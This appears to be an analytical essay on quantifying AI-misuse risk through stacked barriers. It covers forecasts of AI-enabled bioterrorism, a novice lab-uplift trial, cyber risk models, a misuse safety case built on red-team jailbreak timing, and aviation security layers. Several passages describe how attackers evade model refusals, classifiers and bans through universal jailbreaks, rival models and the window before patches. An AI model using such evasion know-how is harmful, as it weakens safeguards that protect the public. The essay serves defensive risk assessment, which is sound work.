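### How good were the forecasts?

It will be years before anyone can score a forecast of a rare epidemic, and even then one year with or without an epidemic would be little evidence of whether 0.3% was right. But there is already evidence on some of the experts' other predictions.

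The experts greatly underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would advance. The median respondent expected AI to match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030. Williams and colleagues ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched such a team in April 2025. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% if AI had this capability, so by their own reasoning many of the experts should have abandoned the 0.3% baseline within months.

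Someone can be wrong about when a capability will arrive and still be right about what it would do. Laboratory experiments are more useful than benchmarks for testing predictions about what a capability would do. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe one such experiment in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 novices and gave them laboratory materials, minimal instructions, and eight weeks to work. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models from the summer of 2025. Some of the models had their biosecurity safeguards turned off.

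The trial covered tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Three of them mattered most:

- growing human cells and keeping them alive over several generations;
- assembling pieces of DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA;
- inserting DNA into human cells so that they produce adeno-associated virus, which researchers often use to carry genes.

Before the results were available, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete all three.

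| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. This may be chance, since there were only 17 of them and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. All three groups greatly overestimated how much the models would help.

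The trial was too small to show that the models were useless. The percentages correspond to five successes in one group and four in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the models runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial could easily have missed an improvement that nearly doubled the success rate. The result does count against the 15-point gap between the median forecasts. It applies only to novices using mid-2025 models on three tasks that fall well short of making and releasing a weapon.

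Experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, while a partly different group overestimated how much AI would help people in the lab. Correcting the 1.25% for both errors would be hard, because a forecast of the whole outcome doesn't show how much weight an expert gave to either assumption.

### What the forecasters did with the trial result

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, then asked again three months later, after respondents had seen the trial result. Their definition is broader than the earlier study's because it counts outbreaks that cause at least 100,000 deaths or \$1 trillion in damage, and includes accidental releases as well as attacks.

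The median forecast was initially 0.3%. The middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Of the 65 respondents who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The 15 respondents who had best predicted the trial result started lower, at 0.18%, and fell to 0.10%. Forecasts were much closer together in the second survey, but respondents had by then seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, and people who see others' forecasts often converge whether or not those forecasts are right.

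When asked about hypothetical future trials, the forecasters gave a median outbreak risk of 0.3% if 5% of participants succeeded at the laboratory tasks, 0.7% if language models raised that rate to 25%, and 1.3% if half succeeded. In a simple chained estimate, raising the success rate of one step from 5% to 25% would make an outbreak five times as likely, but the forecasters' median little more than doubled.

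One explanation is that much of the risk doesn't depend on that step. The three medians lie close to a straight line, on which every ten points of success add a little over 0.2 points of risk. At a success rate of zero, the line would still give a risk of about 0.2%. This would suggest that the group attributed around two thirds of the present risk to something other than novices with new laboratory skills, such as trained biologists or accidents. This is an inference from group medians, and individual respondents may have reasoned differently. The pattern can't be seen from the single figure of 0.3%, and it appeared only because the researchers asked about the overall risk at different success rates for one step.

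### Asking for each step of a cyberattack

Murray and colleagues start from the steps. Their cyber risk models cover nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each, the expected loss per year is

$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

To estimate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues use MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do in computer networks. It sorts their behaviour into 14 tactics, such as getting in ("Initial Access"), moving from one machine to the next ("Lateral Movement") and taking data out ("Exfiltration"). The researchers include a tactic in a scenario only if failing at it would ruin the attack, and they assume the attacker must succeed at every tactic they include.

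Their rules for choosing tactics prevent some double counting. An attacker who cannot gather information about any target will never launch an attack, so in some scenarios they treat information gathering as certain to succeed and account for failures by lowering the number of attempts. In other scenarios they leave out the evasion of defences, because an attacker's skill at hiding already affects the chances of success at other steps.

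#### Steps that repeat

An intruder may have to move between machines many times during one attack. A method that has worked once will probably work again, so using the first move's probability for every move would make the estimate too low. Suppose the first move succeeds half the time, and each of the next three succeeds 95% of the time if the earlier ones did. The chance of completing all four is 43%, but multiplying four 50% chances together gives 6%.

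To avoid multiplying probabilities as if repeated uses of a tactic were independent, Murray and colleagues ask experts for one joint probability that covers every use of the tactic in the attack. In effect, this returns to asking for the whole outcome within each tactic, and experts must guess how many times the tactic will be used and how much easier it gets. They acknowledge that this makes the question harder and may make the answers worse.

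#### Steps that depend on one another

They condition each tactic's probability of success only on success at the previous tactic. They argue that experts needn't think about all the earlier tactics separately, because the attack fails if any tactic fails.

This works if the expert pictures an attacker who has completed every earlier step. If the expert considers only the previous step, the estimate misses some of the dependence between barriers. In the two-group example of novices and skilled attackers, 34% of all attackers who could keep an account open would get past supplier screening. Among those who could also fool the refusals, 68% would, because a much larger share of them are skilled. Conditioning every barrier on the previous one alone gives an overall pass rate of 3.0%. That is closer than the 1.6% from multiplying standalone rates, but still less than half the true rate of 7.1%.

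The cyber models reduce this problem in two ways. Each scenario specifies the type of attacker, so experts are not averaging over groups as different as teenagers and intelligence agencies. Experts also give their probabilities for a stated level of AI capability, which may help attackers at several steps at once. These common causes distort a chained estimate less because every probability already takes them into account.

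Independence returns at a lower level, when the authors break a tactic down into the techniques an attacker might use. If the attacker needs all of them, they multiply the chances. If any one is enough and the attacker can try them all, they use

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A)P(B)$$

which holds only when A and B are independent. Two techniques with a 50% chance each then give the attacker a 75% chance. If one security product blocks both or neither, the true figure is 50%, and the formula exaggerates the risk.

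An expert's own estimates are also correlated, because someone who thinks defences are poor will tend to give high numbers throughout. Suppose one expert says 20% for each of three steps and another says 80%. Averaging their answers at each step and then multiplying gives 12.5%. Multiplying each expert's answers first gives 0.8% and 51.2%, which average 26%. Murray and colleagues preserve this correlation with a simulation that picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's range, calculates the loss, and repeats the process many times.

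### What the cyber models found

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part. Each expert estimated how the risk factors in one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, would change if AI could solve certain tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. With ten factors and five tasks per test, a complete set came to 50 estimates, each with a range and an explanation. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

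This was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five different cybersecurity experts instead. In the one scenario with both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are also multiplied together to calculate total risk, the human estimates produced a much larger increase in risk, in places more than ten times as large.

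In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss. It fell in the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. AI is unlikely to make these attackers less dangerous. The paper attributes the decreases to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to cause friction and often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Removing a range's long upper tail lowers its average, even if the best guess hardly changes.

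No single factor explained the increase across scenarios. In some, AI mainly added attackers, while in others it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. Defenders could learn from that pattern even if the dollar amounts were wrong, though eight of the nine scenarios rely on a language model's estimates of what language models can do. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

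The risk models' main gap for estimating what barriers achieve is that they leave out the AI company's barriers. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI system, on the grounds that determined people can still jailbreak even the leading models. They suggest that later versions could include the chance of getting that access as a multiplier. That multiplier should apply only to the uplift, the risk that AI adds. If the expected loss is \$100 million a year without AI and \$300 million with it, and 18% of attackers get access, the expected loss becomes \$136 million. Multiplying the whole \$300 million by 18% would give \$54 million, which wrongly assumes that refusals also prevent attacks that don't depend on AI.

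The models also leave out defenders' responses and treat each step as either a success or a failure. An intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts the same as one who gets in unseen, although the first is more likely to be caught later. Data would help show how much this matters, but attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims can report only the attacks they notice.

### Which method shows the dependence

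A forecast of the whole outcome can include every kind of dependence, but it doesn't show what the expert assumed. Two people who accept the medians in the epidemic study could both forecast 0.4% for different reasons. One thinks that model safeguards remove about 90% of the added risk, and that anyone who gets past them is skilled enough to fool a DNA supplier as well. The other thinks that each measure removes 68% of the added risk and that they fail independently. The first would expect almost nothing from a third safeguard of the same strength, while the second would expect it to remove another two thirds of the remaining added risk. This difference matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to pay for a third safeguard.

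Asking for a forecast of each step reveals the disagreement, because the first expert would have to say that screening stops nobody who has already beaten the model's safeguards. But this only works if the question about each barrier is conditional on the attacker having passed the earlier ones. If an analyst asks for standalone rates and multiplies them, the result leaves out the dependence between barriers, which an expert who forecasts the epidemic directly may have allowed for.

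*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model multiplies the number of people at three levels of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape being caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack would start an epidemic. The result is 0.15% without AI help and 1.0% with AI that coaches people in both laboratory work and planning, assuming no new safeguards. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave both their own values for the steps and overall judgements. Their medians were 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it.

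These figures are of the same order of magnitude as those in the epidemic study, but they only weakly confirm it because Righetti co-wrote both studies and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run both surveys.

Because the steps are published, other people can check them. In Righetti's summary table, the share "caught or stopped" is 67% for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology and 33% for everyone else, which is odd if training helps. Multiplying the central values as labelled gives a risk of 2.4% with AI help, compared with a published median of 1.05%. If the row instead shows the share who escape, the product is 1.4%, which is closer to the median, and trained biologists escape more often than others, as one would expect. An exact match is unlikely either way because the simulation uses ranges rather than central values.

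In the same row, the share of attackers caught or stopped stays the same when AI improves, even though the planning coach is supposed to help them get around DNA screening and avoid the police. Righetti instead raises the share of people who could make a virus and, among those without a biology doctorate, the share who would try. A reader who thinks the coach would also weaken the barriers can change the share caught or stopped and recalculate, which isn't possible with a forecast of 0.4%.

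## A safety case that counts the attacker's time

An expert's estimate that a barrier stops, say, 82% of attackers is hard to check because few people can watch real attackers. But a company can hire testers and time how long they need to get a forbidden answer out of its AI model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) builds a risk estimate on that measurement. It estimates how long a barrier delays an attacker, and then how many attackers would give up before finishing, rather than how likely the barrier is to stop one.

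A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the method formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to carmaking, healthcare and other fields. The writer of a safety case starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each can rest on a test result or an expert's judgement. Clymer and colleagues' main claim is that an AI assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm through one kind of misuse.

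The safety case describes a hypothetical developer and considers only novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than \$30,000. An attempt counts if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The assistant refuses harmful requests, and classifiers check both the request and the answer. Users who keep making suspicious requests get a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and identity checks make it hard to open a new account. Staff report the worst cases to the police. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could afford them, and retrains its model and classifiers on them every 24 hours. Some of these measures are already in use. A risk report by Anthropic covers real-time classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty and rapid response.

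### Timing the testers

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests like those an attacker would need to make. Testers (the red team) then try to get answers from the guarded assistant, in any order and with any wording. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they have got the assistant to fulfill after a given time spent evading the safeguards.

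Measuring the attacker's time avoids confusing single requests with whole attempts, which can distort a chained estimate. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 60 requests, each try takes an hour, and 18% of tries succeed. The attacker needs 333 hours on average, or about 42 eight-hour days. But if the attacker can spend 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on every request, the delay is only five days. A tester's curve would show this difference, which the 18% pass rate per try doesn't capture.

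The developer tests account bans separately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped write the paper, explains in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that testing all safeguards at once is often impractical. Testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would be erratic. So in the main test they keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. To decide how much time to add, the developer has a second team try to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for methods that testers cannot legally try.

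This design captures some of the dependence between refusals and bans, because the developer records both evasion time and bans for each tester. A tester who gets past the model's refusals by sending hundreds of odd prompts, for example, will collect many more bans than a careful one. The design also avoids counting bans twice, because it counts them only as time.

Clymer and colleagues want any errors to overstate the risk. The developer hires skilled testers, gives them at least the resources a novice would have, and pays bonuses for success. Testers may not own shares in the company, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. Testers also learn how good each answer is, whereas a novice might waste weeks on a wrong one.

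The results still depend heavily on the testers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change what the team finds, and that finding nothing doesn't show the risk is low. Far more people will look for jailbreaks after release than before, so Clymer and colleagues would keep testing for as long as the assistant is available.

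### From delay to risk

Clymer and colleagues compare three situations: no AI assistant ($A_{\text{none}}$), an assistant without safeguards ($A_{\text{pre}}$), and an assistant with them ($A_{\text{post}}$). Their model uses these quantities:

- $T$ is the time an attacker is willing to invest, and $f_T(t)$ is its probability density, which describes how common each length of effort $t$ is.
- $a$ is the expected number of attempts, here per year.
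- $D$ is the expected damage per successful attempt.
- $p_{\text{none}}(t)$, $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ are the chances of success after investing time $t$ in each of the three situations.
- $r$ is the number of harmful requests the attacker has had answered.
- $Q$ is the number of such requests an attacker makes per day when nothing blocks them.
- $E(r)$ is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests, including the time lost to bans. It is a random variable with density $f_{E,r}$, because some people find a way through sooner than others.

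The expected damage in a year, $R$, and the uplift, $U$, are

$$R(A_{\text{none}}) = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

$$R(A_{\text{post}}) = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

$$U(A_{\text{post}}) = R(A_{\text{post}}) - R(A_{\text{none}})$$

The integral weights the chance of success at each length of effort by how many attackers would try for that long. At least one text copy of the paper has $p_{\text{pre}}$ in the equation for $R(A_{\text{none}})$, but by the definitions, it should be $p_{\text{none}}$. With $p_{\text{pre}}$, $U$ would compare the guarded assistant with the unguarded one, and would be negative whenever the safeguards worked.

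One more equation brings in the testers' results:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

An attacker who makes three requests a day needs 20 days to make 60 requests. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 40 days, the attacker has the same chance of success after 60 days with the safeguards as after 20 days without them. Safeguards therefore shift the curve of success probability against time to the right, and the risk falls because fewer people keep trying long enough to succeed.

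The experts have little evidence for the curves they start from. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team reports rarely measure what motivated people could do with ordinary tools such as web search, so they provide little data for $p_{\text{none}}$. Trials that compare people with and without AI could help estimate both $p_{\text{none}}$ and $p_{\text{pre}}$, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cautions that the results of such trials depend on the participants, the tasks and the duration. The laboratory trial with 153 novices lasted eight weeks, so it cannot show what a novice would achieve after six months.

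### How long attackers persist

In this invented example, an attacker succeeds after a fixed number of days' work and never before. The integral then reduces to the share of attackers willing to work that long. The work takes 90 days without AI and 20 with an unguarded assistant. Evading refusals and classifiers adds 30 days, and bans add 10.

The results depend on how quickly attackers give up. In one version, the share still working after $t$ days falls exponentially, as $e^{-t/30}$, so the average attacker is willing to spend 30 days. In the other, the share falls more slowly, as $1/(1+t/30)$. Neither version includes the two-week minimum.

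| Situation | Days needed | Share who last, exponential | Share who last, slower decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 90 | 5% | 25% |
| AI without safeguards | 20 | 51% | 60% |
| AI with refusals and classifiers | 50 | 19% | 38% |
| AI with refusals, classifiers and bans | 60 | 14% | 33% |

The safeguards leave 18% of the risk that the unguarded assistant would add if persistence is exponential, and 24% if it declines more slowly. Total risk differs much more, with 14% of attempts succeeding in the first case and 33% in the second, although the testers measured the same delays.

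Only in the exponential version do added delays work like multiplied pass rates. A delay of 30 days always leaves 37% of those who would otherwise have lasted, and 10 more days always leave 72%, whatever came before. The share who last can therefore be written as a chained estimate:

$$e^{-60/30} = e^{-20/30}\times e^{-30/30}\times e^{-10/30} \approx 0.51\times0.37\times0.72 \approx 0.14$$

With the slower decline, bans alone would leave 83% of attackers, but they leave 89% of those who have already spent 30 days on evasion. Multiplying the standalone rates would therefore give 31% instead of 33%. That error is small, but it grows with each barrier. With ten barriers that each add 30 days, the product is 0.5%, while the true share is 8.6%.

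The reason is the same as in the example of novices and skilled attackers. If each person has a constant daily chance of quitting, but some people are much more determined than others, the impatient leave first and those who remain are harder to discourage. Such a mixture can produce the curve $1/(1+t/30)$.

Combined delays can also reduce risk more than multiplying their separate effects would predict. If everyone gives up on day 55, refusals and classifiers alone stop nobody, because the work then takes 50 days, and bans alone stop nobody, because it takes 30. Together they stop everyone, because the work takes more than 55 days. The risk estimate therefore depends heavily on the shape of $f_T$, which the red team cannot measure and which Clymer and colleagues leave to experts. Few people who want to cause mass harm have left records of how long they kept trying, so there is little evidence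 of how often they give up after a month or after a year.

An average delay can also mislead. Suppose half of attackers evade the refusals and classifiers immediately and the other half need 60 days, so the average is still 30. With exponential persistence and no bans, 29% of attackers last long enough, compared with 19% when everyone needs 30 days. $E(r)$ therefore has to be a distribution, and a developer should give more weight to one tester who gets through in an afternoon than to several who never do.

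### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They accept that some are false but say a developer can make each one conservative, so that errors overstate the risk. For several of the assumptions, errors seem more likely to understate it.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A novice needs at least two weeks to succeed | A more capable model makes the work faster | Too low |
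| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | AI attracts more attackers, or fear of arrest deters them | Too low or too high |
| Attempts are independent | One attacker publishes a jailbreak and others use it | Too low, unless the testers find it too |
| AI affects risk only through the time needed | AI increases the damage or attracts more attackers | Too low |
| Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | They get some of the answers elsewhere | Too low |
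| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | They ask everything on the day a jailbreak works | Too low |

#### The same requests in the same order

The assumption about order is fairly safe, because testers may start with the easiest requests while a real attacker has to make requests as the work requires. The assumption that attackers keep making the same requests is much harder to defend. Suppose ten of the 60 requests account for 20 of the 30 days of evasion, and the attacker can find those ten answers in textbooks in five days. The attempt then takes 45 days instead of 60. With exponential persistence, 22% of attackers last that long instead of 14%, and the risk that AI adds is about twice as high as the developer calculated. The test misses this time saving because testers score only for answers from the assistant they are testing, although they may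 use the internet and other AI models to find jailbreaks.

Attackers can also switch to another assistant. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost of jailbreaking leading models differs more than a hundredfold between developers. If an equally capable rival model takes only two days to jailbreak and has no effective bans, an attacker needs 22 days, and 48% of attackers persist that long. Better safeguards on the first assistant then don't reduce the total risk.

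Rival models also make the baseline ambiguous. If two companies offer equally weak assistants and each includes the other's in its baseline, each can say that its own product adds no risk, even though together they have raised the share of attempts that succeed from 5% to 48%. Clymer and colleagues define the baseline as a world where the assistant in question isn't deployed, so a developer would still have to decide whether the experts should assume that competitors' models are available in that world.

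#### AI affects risk only through time

The equations are somewhat more flexible than this assumption suggests. The curve $p_{\text{pre}}$ can be above $p_{\text{none}}$ at every point, so the model can represent an assistant that helps people who would have failed without it, however long they worked. But $a$, $D$ and $f_T$ are the same in all three situations, so AI in the model can't bring in more attackers, make attacks more damaging or keep discouraged people going. In the nine cyber risk models of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI raised the number of attackers and the damage as well as the chance of success.

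Suppose there would be ten attempts a year without AI, and the assistant attracts ten more. With exponential persistence, the assistant then adds 2.2 successful attacks a year with safeguards in place. If the number of attempts stayed fixed at ten, the equations would give 0.9.

Safeguards might also discourage people more than the model assumes, which treats a day spent rewording refused requests the same as a day of progress in the laboratory. Someone who has been refused all week and then warned about a ban may well give up sooner. The tests can't show this effect, because the developer pays the testers to continue.

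#### A fixed number of requests a day

The test of rapid patching relies on this assumption. In the hypothetical case, experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day, so the developer patches a jailbreak after 24 hours or three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. If a real attacker could use 60 answers at once, a jailbreak that lasted one day would be enough for the whole project, and the measured evasion time would far overestimate the real one.

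#### What the list leaves out

The equations model patience and evasion time separately, as if they were unrelated. Suppose half of attackers are willing to spend 50 days on average and the other half only 10, again with exponential persistence within each group. Suppose also that half of all attackers are skilled enough to evade the refusals and classifiers at once, while the others need 60 days. Ignoring bans, 25% of attackers last long enough if patience and skill are unrelated, 34% if the patient attackers are the skilled ones, and 17% if the impatient attackers are. The chained estimate has the same problem with covariance. Restricting the model to novices should reduce the problem, though people with little relevant experience can still differ greatly in patience and in skill at jailbreaking.

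The equations also set no lower limit on the risk with a guarded assistant. If the safeguards added 100 days, the attempt would take 120, and with exponential persistence only 1.8% of attackers would last that long. Without AI, the work takes 90 days, and 5% would last. Attackers who realised that working without AI was faster would ignore the assistant, so the uplift would be close to zero. The equations instead give a negative uplift, as if the safeguards prevented attacks that do not involve AI.

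### Where suppliers and police come in

Clymer and colleagues have no separate term for supplier screening or policing. They suggest that measures outside the AI company reduce either the damage from a successful attack or the chance of success, both without AI ($p_{\text{none}}$) and with an unguarded AI ($p_{\text{pre}}$). Supplier screening would therefore change both probabilities. If screening by DNA companies adds 15 days to every attacker's work, and persistence is exponential, then 39% fewer attackers succeed, with or without AI, so the uplift also falls by 39%. An analyst who changed only $p_{\text{pre}}$ would miss the benefit against people who never use AI and would underestimate the danger from AI.

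The equation that shifts the curve makes another independence assumption. It gives people who have beaten the safeguards the same chance of success as all novices would have had without safeguards. If people who can fool an AI model are also better at fooling a DNA company, their chance is higher than the equation assumes. The developer could deal with this by asking experts about the people likely to get through, but would then need to know who they are.

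Policing fits the model less well, because an arrest ends an attempt instead of slowing it down. The longer an attempt lasts, the more chances the police have. If attackers face a 1% risk of arrest each day, 82% avoid arrest for 20 days, but only 55% for 60 days. Safeguards that only delay attackers would then also make policing more effective, and assuming that 82% evade the police however long their attempts take would understate the combined protection. Tips from the AI company could help further. Staff in the hypothetical company do report the worst users, but the equations include only the time attackers lose to bans, so an arrest that follows from a report doesn't reduce the estimated risk.

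The safety case leaves out skilled attackers entirely. It includes a claim that the assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one route to harm, and the evidence for this is an expert assessment of tests of the model's capabilities. In the two-group example, skilled attackers accounted for 93% of successes. It's quite possible that AI helps them less than it helps novices, but the developer would have to show that. The approach is also of little use for models that anyone can download and run without a company's safeguards.

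### A sudden loss of safeguards

The delay could disappear overnight if someone published a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer follow three rules: release the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keep testing while it is in use, and correct a dangerous deployment within a month. The developer might do this by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

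A simulation of attackers who start at random times tests whether a month is fast enough. On a chosen day, a jailbreak defeats the safeguards, and the assistant then behaves like the unguarded version. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the faster rate. The jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers in the simulation, which averages over many runs. With the paper's example settings, the risk exceeds the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer that noticed the problem at once would have two months to spare.

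The three-month figure depends on those settings, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response time arbitrary. In the invented example with exponential persistence, success with an unguarded assistant takes only 20 days. If attackers were making steady progress before the jailbreak, their success rate would double after about ten days and reach the full unguarded level after 20. A developer that took a month to respond would be too late for any threshold below that level. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too slow if a jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

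Their published pseudo-code also seems to lengthen the lag. It records a success on the day an attacker would have stopped working, even if the weapon was ready earlier. If attackers instead strike as soon as they can, everyone the safeguards had delayed finishes within a short period. In the invented example, there would be about six times as many successes as usual in the first 20 days after the jailbreak.

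A developer may also take much longer than a month to notice that a safeguard isn't working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed itself. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. This doesn't show that anyone misused the access. A red team testing the public product would not find a gap like this, because that product's classifiers would be working normally. The safety case needs the separate claim that safeguards stay in place everywhere, which Clymer and colleagues support mainly with the developer's promise to follow the three rules.

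### Criticism and an alternative

Clymer and colleagues call the uplift calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but advise caution when a safety case depends on the model's details. Choosing cautious values for every input doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate might then raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. Much of the evidence in their outline is also expert judgement that the requests are representative and that the assumptions and parameters are conservative. The timed tests reduce how much experts must guess, but the result still depends on their remaining guesses.

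Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for advanced AI, including this one, concentrate on whether a finished system is safe to release, while engineers in other industries build the argument from the start of design until they retire the system. They add that none of the AI safety cases they list had gone through formal peer review. The complaint about timing is only partly fair here, since Clymer and colleagues keep testing after release, but their argument leaves out choices made during training, such as removing dangerous material from the data, which they discuss only in an appendix.

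Ryan Greenblatt raises a more practical objection in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). He predicts that emphasising safety cases would by default lead developers to write bad ones and make their employees less likely to look for evidence of danger. He would rather have companies publish reports that collect the evidence on risk, possibly including a safety case for others to criticise. His worry applies especially to a model like this one, where a developer that wants to release its product also chooses the experts who estimate how soon attackers give up.

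Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simpler method. They estimate the harm that AI adds when anyone can use a model through a public service, then multiply it by a number that depends on how the model is released. The number is 1 for public access, lower if the company checks its customers, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model. This brings back something like a pass rate, and they chose the values themselves. They also say they neglect correlation between the stages of an attack. For cyberattacks, they calculate that restricted access would have to reduce the added harm to about 1.5% of its level under public access to meet a \$1 billion benchmark, though they call the figure illustrative.

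The time model can show how demanding such a target would be. In the invented example, AI saves an attacker 70 days, and the safeguards use up 40 of them. The safeguards would have to use up about 66 days with exponential persistence, or about 68 with the slower decline, to leave only 1.5% of the risk the unguarded assistant adds. However patient attackers are, the developer would have to make the assistant almost useless to them.

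## The eighteen layers of aviation security

Airport security also stacks barriers, and it has faced real attackers for decades. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs it in the United States, lists 21 "layers of security". In 2010, a TSA official wrote in International Airport Review that the layers' value is "multiplied" when they work together. *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) does that multiplication and publishes every input. Mark Stewart is an engineer, and John Mueller is a political scientist who has long argued that the United States overspends on counterterrorism.

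Stewart and Mueller consider a narrow scenario in which a well-organised terrorist group has not been deterred from trying to bring down an airliner with a bomb that a passenger carries on board. They leave out five of the TSA's layers because these have little or no bearing on such an attack: inspection of checked bags, crew vetting, random checks on airport staff, hardened cockpit doors and armed pilots. They then add two layers that aren't security measures, the chance that the bomb is defective and the chance that the aircraft survives the explosion.

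### From words to percentages

There is little data on how often each layer stops a plot, so Stewart and Mueller mostly started from verbal judgements. They translated these into numbers with a scale adapted from a thesis by Fletcher, a former chief risk officer at the TSA. "Almost certainly not" means 5%, "highly improbable" 15%, "probably not" 25% and "chances about even" 50%. They gave 1% to layers whose contribution they thought was negligible. They call the result a disruption rate, which is the same as an interdiction probability.

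Three of the larger numbers were set in other ways. The checkpoint's rate was 25% until they raised it to 30% to allow for PreCheck, a programme that checks low-risk passengers less so that staff can examine the others more closely. The 35% for defective bombs comes from experience in the Middle East and North Africa, and the 50% for the aircraft comes from descriptions of bombings since 1960.

| Layer | Interdiction probability | Left out of 10,000 attempts |
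|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence | 15% | 8,500 |
| 2. International partnerships | 5% | 8,075 |
| 3. Customs and border protection | 5% | 7,671 |
| 4. Joint Terrorism Task Force (FBI, police and tip-offs) | 25% | 5,753 |
| 5. No-fly list and passenger prescreening | 5% | 5,466 |
| 6. Visible patrols by mixed security teams | 5% | 5,192 |
| 7. Dogs | 5% | 4,933 |
| 8. Behaviour detection officers | 1% | 4,884 |
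| 9. Travel document checkers | 5% | 4,639 |
| 10. Checkpoint screening | 30% | 3,248 |
| 11. Transportation security inspectors | 1% | 3,215 |
| 12. Bomb appraisal officers | 5% | 3,054 |
| 13. Passenger resistance | 25% | 2,291 |
| 14. Cabin crew resistance | 5% | 2,176 |
| 15. Armed police who happen to be on board | 1% | 2,154 |
| 16. Air marshals (on 20% of flights, stopping 5% of bombs there) | 1% | 2,133 |
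| 17. The bomb is defective | 35% | 1,386 |
| 18. The aircraft survives | 50% | 693 |

In other words, 30.5% of attempts get a bomb on board, and 69.8% of those get past everyone on the aircraft. The bomb then works 65% of the time, and half of the working bombs bring the aircraft down:

$$1 - (0.305 \times 0.698 \times 0.65 \times 0.50) \approx 1 - 0.069 = 93.1\%$$

Weak layers affect this product more than their labels would lead a reader to expect. Seven of the layers before boarding have a rate of 5%, meaning that each will "almost certainly not" stop the attack. Together they stop 30% of the attempts that reach them, the same share as the checkpoint. If each stopped a negligible 1% instead, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 6.9% to 9.3%. Probably no one can tell a 5% layer from a 1% layer by judgement.

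### How much of the 93% is security

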